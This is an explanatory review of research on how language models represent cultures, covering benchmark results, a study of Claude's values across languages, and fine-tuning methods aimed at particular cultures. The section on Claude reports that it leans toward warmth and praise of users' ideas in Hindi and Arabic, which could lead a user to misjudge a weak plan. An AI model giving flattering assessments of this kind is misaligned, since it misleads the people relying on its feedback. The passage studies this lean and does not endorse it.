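*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used an enlarged version of the BLEnD test. The BLEnD team added 17 language-culture pairs, for a total of 33. The additions include Moroccan Arabic, Basque, Irish, Japanese and Sri Lankan Tamil. Local speakers supplied new answers, but the questions were mostly translations of the original 500, so people in the new places had no say in the choice of questions.

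The rules banned teams from training on BLEnD. Sixty-two teams submitted final results, and the organizers also ran GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, with a simple prompt.

| Questions | Best submitted system | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, original places | 98.5% | 87.9% |
| Multiple choice, new places | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| Short answers, new places | 59.5% | 59.5% |

The format of the questions, more than the unfamiliarity of the cultures, explains the drop from 98.5 to 59.5 percent. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the new multiple-choice questions than on the original ones, so the new places are not harder. It scored 33 points lower on the new short-answer questions than on the new multiple-choice ones. These two sets don't cover exactly the same places, but a difference this large fits the change in format, because recognizing that three options belong elsewhere is much easier than producing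 an answer that five local people also gave.

Training on the public data probably also accounts for part of the difference. BLEnD has been online since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that the developers of GPT-5 and Gemini used it in training. Banning the competing teams from training on it cannot prevent that. The best system beat GPT-4.1 by almost 11 points on multiple-choice questions about the original places, but only 2 points on those about the new ones. That system also used several rounds of voting and debate between models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

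The short answers give stronger evidence. The winning short-answer system, from the team king001, looks up documents about the region and passes them to GPT-5.2. On the original questions it scored 100 percent for China and 97.8 percent for Ethiopia, with the same Ethiopian score in Amharic and English. GPT-4.1 scored 35.4 percent in Amharic and 42.2 percent in English. On the new places, king001's system only tied with GPT-4.1, and it scored 32 percent in Moroccan Arabic. Better knowledge of the world is unlikely to explain why the system agreed almost perfectly with five Ethiopians who often disagreed among themselves, yet did poorly on Morocco. The answers may have come from GPT-5.2's training or from the documents it was given, but either way the original questions no longer measure what a model knows about a place.

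This makes the new short answers the best available guide, though 59.5 percent is probably too low. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers, they rated it 18 points higher than the software did. Ousidhoum and colleagues chose not to score by similarity of meaning because a similar answer can still be culturally wrong. For example, a croissant for breakfast is not the same as cake or bread. Their objection is reasonable, but exact matching marks many correct answers wrong in languages such as Persian, where words take many forms.

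The tie between GPT-4.1 and a system built on a newer model may also mean that the answer key limits the scores more than the models do. Researchers could test this by giving the test to local people who did not help write the key. If those people scored 65 percent, the models would already be close to the highest score one could expect, while a score of 90 percent would mean that the models still lacked much of what local people know.

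Scores still differ between languages. GPT-4.1 scored 78.6 percent on France in French and 67.4 percent in English, but on Ireland it scored 41.0 percent in Irish and 60.0 percent in English. Its best result was 85.2 percent for Singapore in English, ahead of Australia at 72.0 percent, so Western countries do not always score higher than others.

### Which countries models bring up

Every BLEnD question names the country it is about. In ordinary conversation people often leave this out, and early GPT models then tended to default to English-speaking culture. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues asked questions in languages other than English about things such as holidays and songs, and the answers often reflected English-speaking culture.

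*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) asked a range of models open questions about culture and found a marked preference for Japan instead. One of the SemEval teams, which worked with several companies' models, also noticed stereotypes about Japan when it read a sample of its system's answers.

This is compatible with the Western lean in survey answers, because surveys measure the positions a model takes, on divorce for example, while open questions measure which examples it chooses. A model could give the survey answers of a typical Dutch person and still choose a Japanese tea ceremony when someone asks for an interesting tradition. Mentioning a country often also doesn't mean that a model represents it accurately. Daryani and colleagues found that Japan was among the five places whose values recent models predicted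 worst.

According to an automated summary of the paper, the preference appears to emerge during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples of good answers, rather than during the earlier training on large amounts of text. If so, the amount of writing about Japan on the web is not the main cause, and developers could reduce the preference by changing a relatively small set of examples. Answers were also more varied in English and other languages with plenty of training text, according to the same summary. People who use a less common language would then get a narrower picture of the world as well as less accurate answers about their own country.

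### How Claude's values differ between languages

*Claude's values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, examines what users actually ask Claude, whereas researchers outside the AI companies usually have to invent their questions. It covers 309,815 conversations in which someone gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job or a conflict with a friend. The study sampled equally from three Claude models and the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

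The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's responses and merged them by hand into 339. Claude then went through every conversation and marked each value as present or absent in the response. A statistical method looked for values that tend to occur together and arranged them along four axes:

- **Deference or caution:** accommodating what the person wants, or guarding against risk and harm.
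- **Warmth or rigor:** encouragement and positive framing, or accuracy and precision.
- **Depth or brevity:** explaining at length, or doing only what the person asked.
- **Candor or execution:** being open about uncertainty, or delivering a polished and confident result.

People who write to Claude in Hindi may have different problems and use a different tone from people who write in Russian. The researchers therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. The remaining differences should come from how Claude responds to similar requests, but the controls cover only what the labels capture. If users of one language are younger or more expert, for instance, this may still account for some of the difference in Claude's responses.

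Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigor. Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful and more often praised people's ideas. It leaned most toward rigor in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential and briefest in Arabic, most cautious and thorough in English, most candid in Dutch, and most focused on execution in Indonesian.

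These are differences in emphasis, and the four axes capture only 15 percent of the variation in the values Claude expressed. The largest average lean of any of the three models on any axis was 0.24 standard deviations, which is small compared with the differences between individual conversations. A user would probably not notice a shift of that size in a single reply, but it could add up over millions of conversations.

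Anthropic does not treat the differences as faults in themselves, because languages have different conventions and a reply that seems friendly in one may seem cold or gushing in another. But the differences could also arise because Claude follows its intended behaviour less closely in languages where Anthropic has less training data, or a different mix of it. Anthropic doesn't yet know which explanation is right. Its written principles for Claude do not cover how values should vary with language, and it has not yet asked speakers of these languages what they would prefer.

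The study has no human reference data like those in the WVS or BLEnD. It shows that Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian, but not whether Claude is warmer than a Hindi-speaking adviser would be, so the results don't show in which language Claude is better aligned. Claude also did the labelling, and it may have counted ordinary courtesy in Hindi or Arabic as warmth. Native speakers could check this by labelling a sample.

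In an example from Anthropic, two people ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of how good it is. To test whether such a difference is harmful, researchers could run this as an experiment with groups of Hindi and Russian speakers and ask them whether they would invest in the plan. If both groups reached the same judgment, the extra warmth in the Hindi feedback would be a matter of manners. But if the Hindi speakers thought a weak plan was strong, Claude would have served them worse, even if its tone felt natural.

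## Training models toward particular cultures

Cultural prompting can only draw on what a model has already learned. Cultural fine-tuning, further training on data from a culture, might add what is missing, and users would no longer have to name their country in every conversation. Most researchers who have tried it trained their models on answers to the World Values Survey (WVS).

### How CultureLLM works

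One of the first popular methods, *CultureLLM*, came from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Microsoft Research. It works as follows:

1. **Choosing questions.** The researchers picked 50 WVS questions on seven topics, including migration, security and religion, and rewrote them in a question-and-answer format. Every culture gets the same questions, paired with its own average answers.
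2. **Rewording.** GPT-4 rewrites each question with a different sentence structure. Software then scores how similar each new sentence is to the original, where 1 is the maximum, and discards those that score 0.8 or less. Five rewordings of each question remain.
3. **Replacing words.** GPT-4 suggests synonyms for some of the words in each rewording. After another similarity check, two versions of each rewording remain, which makes 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 samples.
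4. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the original questions and the 500 samples. They made one model for each of nine cultures, at a cost of about $6 each, and a joint model whose prompt tells it which culture to represent. All the training text was in English.

They tested the models on 59 sets of texts in the nine languages. The culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 percent on average and roughly matched GPT-4, while the joint model beat GPT-3.5 by a little over 4 percent. The method helped less with Llama 2, an open model, whose average score rose from 0.391 to 0.409 on a scale from 0 to 1.

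The researchers also trained models without some of the steps to see which ones mattered. Training on the 50 original questions alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and both the rewording and the synonyms improved results further. Adding samples helped on most tasks up to 500, but with 1,000 the models did worse on all of them. The researchers suspect overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. This is plausible because the rewordings repeat the same 50 questions without adding new information about a culture.

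### What the gains measure

In nearly all of these tests, the model classifies a text, for example as hate speech or spam. Culture plausibly affects what people find offensive, but it has little to do with recognizing spam in Turkish. One of the six Korean test sets comes from a collection of English Reddit posts. None of these tests directly measures whether the Korean model's answers about family or religion match those of Koreans.

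The models may also have improved for a reason unrelated to culture. GPT-3.5 often replied that it could not judge a sentence without context, while the trained models usually gave a clear answer. Their training questions all had one definite answer, so they may simply have learned to give definite answers.

The researchers ran one test with open-ended questions, in which Google's Gemini Pro judged whether CultureLLM's or GPT-3.5's answers better fitted each culture. It chose CultureLLM's answers for eight of the nine cultures. But Gemini's judgment is a poor substitute for that of people from those cultures, especially since the researchers started from the premise that such models lean toward the West.

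The training data also contains errors. One WVS question is whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life. *CultureLLM* presents a rewording about bringing "vanity" to one's parents as equivalent, and it passed the similarity check. Such errors may be rare, since 50 people who compared 100 pairs of sentences rated their similarity 4.6 out of 5 on average, but the check evidently can't be relied on to catch changes in meaning.

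The target answers are a bigger concern. The Arabic model is trained on the average of the answers from Jordan and Iraq, and the Spanish model on the average of those from Mexico and Argentina. The researchers checked that the paired countries gave consistent answers, but this doesn't show that Jordan and Iraq represent Morocco or Egypt. One comparison was also unfair. The researchers tested whether giving GPT-3.5 Wikipedia text about each culture would work as well as training, but the Spanish text described Spain, and the Portuguese text described Portugal even though the Portuguese tests came from Brazil.

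Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured agreement with the WVS directly. They had Llama 3 answer almost 13,000 generated questions with and without a country in the prompt, then trained it on the answers that changed when the prompt named a country, covering 18 countries. Training raised the average score with cultural prompting from 66.2 to 67.3, or to 68.0 with a variant of the method, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with each country's most common answers. With a more elaborate prompt, training added less than 0.3 points. The small gains make sense because the method only reinforces what the model already associates with a country.

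### Adding stories to the surveys

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on survey data makes models for different cultures behave differently. They applied CultureLLM's method to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of ten cultures they trained an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original model. They tried every adapter on every culture's tests for offensive language.

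If the training worked as intended, the Korean adapter should do best on the Korean tests, the Turkish adapter on the Turkish tests, and so on. A score called C-DIST divides the result of each culture's own adapter by the best result of any adapter on that culture's tests, and averages these ratios. A perfect score is 1. Llama scored 0.76 after training on the survey alone, so adapters for other cultures often did better than the culture's own.

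The researchers next added NormAd, a collection of short stories about everyday etiquette, and Wikipedia articles about each culture. The table shows these results along with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in subjects such as mathematics and biology.

| Model | Training data | C-DIST | Offensive language | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| | Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
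| | Survey, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 2 | Survey | 0.81 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| | Survey and NormAd | 0.83 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| | Survey, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.73 | 37.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | Survey | 0.92 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| | Survey and NormAd | 0.94 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| | Survey, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.86 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently make the models more culturally distinct. Adding NormAd to the survey did so, though the gain was large only for Llama. Adding Wikipedia as well cancelled Llama's gain and left Gemma and Qwen less distinct than the survey alone did. A high C-DIST score like Qwen's could also mean that the adapters hardly differ, because if all ten behaved identically, each would tie for best on every test and the score would be a perfect 1.

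The effect on factual knowledge is also hard to interpret. Llama scored 45.4 on MMLU before this training, 42.8 after survey training and 50.4 once the researchers added NormAd. NormAd's stories about etiquette can't have taught the model subjects such as biology, so it probably got better at answering in the required form. Survey training had a similar effect on the offensive-language tests, where it cut Llama's unusable answers from 21 to 11 percent without improving its score. This supports the suspicion that some of CultureLLM's gains came from better instruction-following.

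### Flattening

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang and colleagues compared models with individual survey respondents. They fine-tuned six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. Each model then answered 31 questions as other people from those countries, given details such as their sex, age, social class and education.

Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and the person's. On ordered scales, near misses earn partial credit. Diversity is the average difference between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100. Alignment rose in all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but their answers became much more uniform:

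| | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| Answers that match the most common human answer | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% | 50% |
| Different options chosen per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |

After training, the models often gave everyone the same answer regardless of country, an extreme form of flattening. Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data did not prevent this. Training also made the models represent some people less well. For example, alignment for one Nigerian profile fell in every model family, in one case from 51.5 to 37.6.

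The human figure of 37.9 includes disagreement between individuals as well as differences between countries, so even a model that gave each country's typical answer perfectly would score lower. But a score of 0.5 means that the differences between countries have almost disappeared too.

The alignment score partly explains how this can look like progress. In the earlier example about ageing parents, 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of people choose the four options. Suppose a model can't predict which residents hold which view. Its alignment is 75 if it always picks option 1, but only 69.5 if it gives each answer as often as the population does, because it often gives a person an answer that someone else would choose. The score therefore rewards a model for ignoring less common answers. But this can't fully explain the trained models' behaviour. When asked about trust in people of another nationality,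 nearly all of the models always answered "do not trust very much", although 54 percent of people answered "somewhat", which would have scored better.

Zhang and colleagues propose a deeper cause, which they call a low-rank bias. They argue that fine-tuning can change a model along only a few independent directions, which is too few to represent many cultures separately. To support this, they recorded which of the model's internal units responded most strongly to each question before and after training. In most cases, fewer than 10 percent of the units most active before training were still among the most active afterwards, and the trained models relied on a narrower set of units.

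They say that this does not prove the cause. Flattening could instead be the cause, since a model that gives everyone the same answer might use fewer units as a result. Training on an unrelated subject might also replace most of the active units, which researchers could check by fine-tuning the same models on cooking recipes, for example.

Small open models are useful for this research because anyone can retrain them and examine how they work internally. A university or small company would also probably adapt a model like this for its own community. The results show that a common training method can raise alignment scores while erasing differences between cultures. They don't show that the largest current models would lose as much of this variation, since those models may have more capacity to represent cultures separately. Zhang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so other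 methods, such as training on people's preferences between answers, may have different effects.

### Helping one group at another's expense

If training on many countries makes a model's answers for different cultures more alike, a narrower correction might do less damage. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes an attempt to improve models only for the people they represented worst. It covers 63 groups from the United States, China and Slovakia, defined by country, sex, age and education. The models had to answer as a member of each group and rate how important God is in their life from 1 to 10.

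For each of two models, the researchers took the five worst-matched groups and trained the model on those groups' most common answers to other WVS questions. They left out all questions about religion so that the model could not memorize the answer. The table gives the normalized Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and those of real people. The averages for the trained groups and for other groups from the same country are calculated from the study's figures.

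| Model | Groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Polish) | 5 American, used in training | 0.342 | 0.284 |
| | 12 other American | 0.266 | 0.274 |
| | 23 Slovak | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| | 23 Chinese | 0.173 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-4B (Chinese) | 5 Chinese, used in training | 0.578 | 0.659 |
| | 18 other Chinese | 0.397 | 0.482 |
| | 23 Slovak | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| | 17 American | 0.348 | 0.301 |

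Bielik's match with the five American groups improved by 16.8 percent, but its match with the average Chinese group worsened by 50.2 percent. Its five worst-matched groups, previously all American, were now all Chinese. Across all 63 groups, its match was slightly worse than before. Training Qwen on Chinese answers backfired, making it a worse match for Chinese people and a better one for Americans.

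The researchers see Bielik's improvement on an untrained subject as a sign that it learned something general about Americans. A simpler explanation is that both models learned to give higher numbers. That would bring their answers closer to those of Americans, 39 percent of whom answer 10, and further from those of Chinese people, 52 percent of whom answer 1. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with only one question. Adding questions on which Americans usually choose low numbers would help, because a model that had learned about Americans should give lower numbers on them.

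### Should a model match majority values?

Even if training worked perfectly, it isn't clear that a model should adopt the values of a population. In an example from *CultureLLM*, the English model learns to disagree that "men make better political leaders than women do", while the Arabic model learns to strongly agree. Other training questions ask whether university matters more for boys and whether men should have priority when jobs are scarce. The researchers say they remain neutral and respect the opinions of all cultures.

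The best argument for matching a model to a population's values is that a model without cultural training already leans toward Western ones, and it is hard to see why a few companies should choose the values of a chatbot used in Amman. Arabic speakers' ratings in the study by Altinisik and colleagues suggest that people may also get worse help from a model that doesn't share their assumptions. Reasonable people also disagree about many of the questions on which cultures differ, such as how much grown children owe their parents.

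The argument against such training is that a view's popularity doesn't make it right, and some popular views concern what other people should be allowed to do. A young woman in Jordan who asks whether to run for office should not get a chatbot trained to say that men are better at it. She may well disagree with the majority, and training the model on the majority's view would make hers even less visible. People who give an answer in a survey also don't necessarily want a chatbot to give the same one. Values change as well, so a model trained on old answers could hold back a change already under way.

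A common reply is that a model can describe a view without endorsing it. It can report how many Jordanians think men make better leaders, and explain why they think so, without agreeing with them. *CultureLLM* makes a similar distinction, describing its aim as mainly "value understanding" rather than value alignment. But its training doesn't fit that description, because the model learns to answer "Do you agree?" with "Strongly agree", not to answer a question about what Jordanians and Iraqis believe. The researchers also consider it an improvement that their models give direct opinions where GPT-3.5 stays neutral.

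Training a model to describe a population's opinions would avoid much of the problem and may also be more accurate. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found models better at stating how a group's opinions divide than at producing individual answers in the right proportions. Description isn't always enough, because a model that moderates comments or advises a parent has to apply some standard. But it is enough in CultureLLM's example, since no user needs a chatbot that itself asserts that women make worse leaders than men.

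### Asking people which answers they prefer

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) directly measured what people want from a chatbot, rather than relying on surveys of what they think about topics such as family or religion. They had 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, choose between four replies to everyday requests, such as for writing help or travel tips. For most requests, two replies leaned toward opposite ends of one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The third was balanced, and the fourth was the usual reply of Meta's Llama 3.3.

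Preferences varied widely within every country, but when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of people had preferences within the range the models covered. This figure may be too low because the main analysis leaves out all cases where someone chose the usual Llama reply, and those people may have been happy with what models already offer.

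This uniformity also affects training on human ratings, because raters can only choose among the replies they see. A rater who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on their faith, but if all the replies are secular, their choice can't show that preference. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time. Asking the model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent.

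The researchers then tested whether models could learn from these more varied replies. GPT-4o simulated a person who always preferred one kind of reply, such as the more traditional one. Fine-tuning with ordinary replies barely changed the models, but with the varied ones, GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's about 70 to 90 percent of the time. This shows that models can learn such a preference, but not that real people would like the result. Zhang, Milli and colleagues don't recommend releasing models trained only toward one of these values.

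They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, an annotator chooses one of four replies, three deliberately varied and one ordinary. The annotator then writes the next message and chooses again. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44 percent include the annotator's explanation of the choice. The typical annotator completed 26 conversations, which is enough data to begin learning that person's preferences.

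The 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged may be the most useful part for pluralistic alignment. Most preference datasets have only one person judge each prompt, so developers can't tell whether a choice reflects a shared view or personal taste. With ten judgments, a developer could see, for example, that six people preferred a secular reply to a message about grief and four preferred a religious one. Training on the majority's choice would again push the model toward giving everyone the same kind of reply. The developer could instead train it to offer both, or to learn from earlier conversations which one a user would want.
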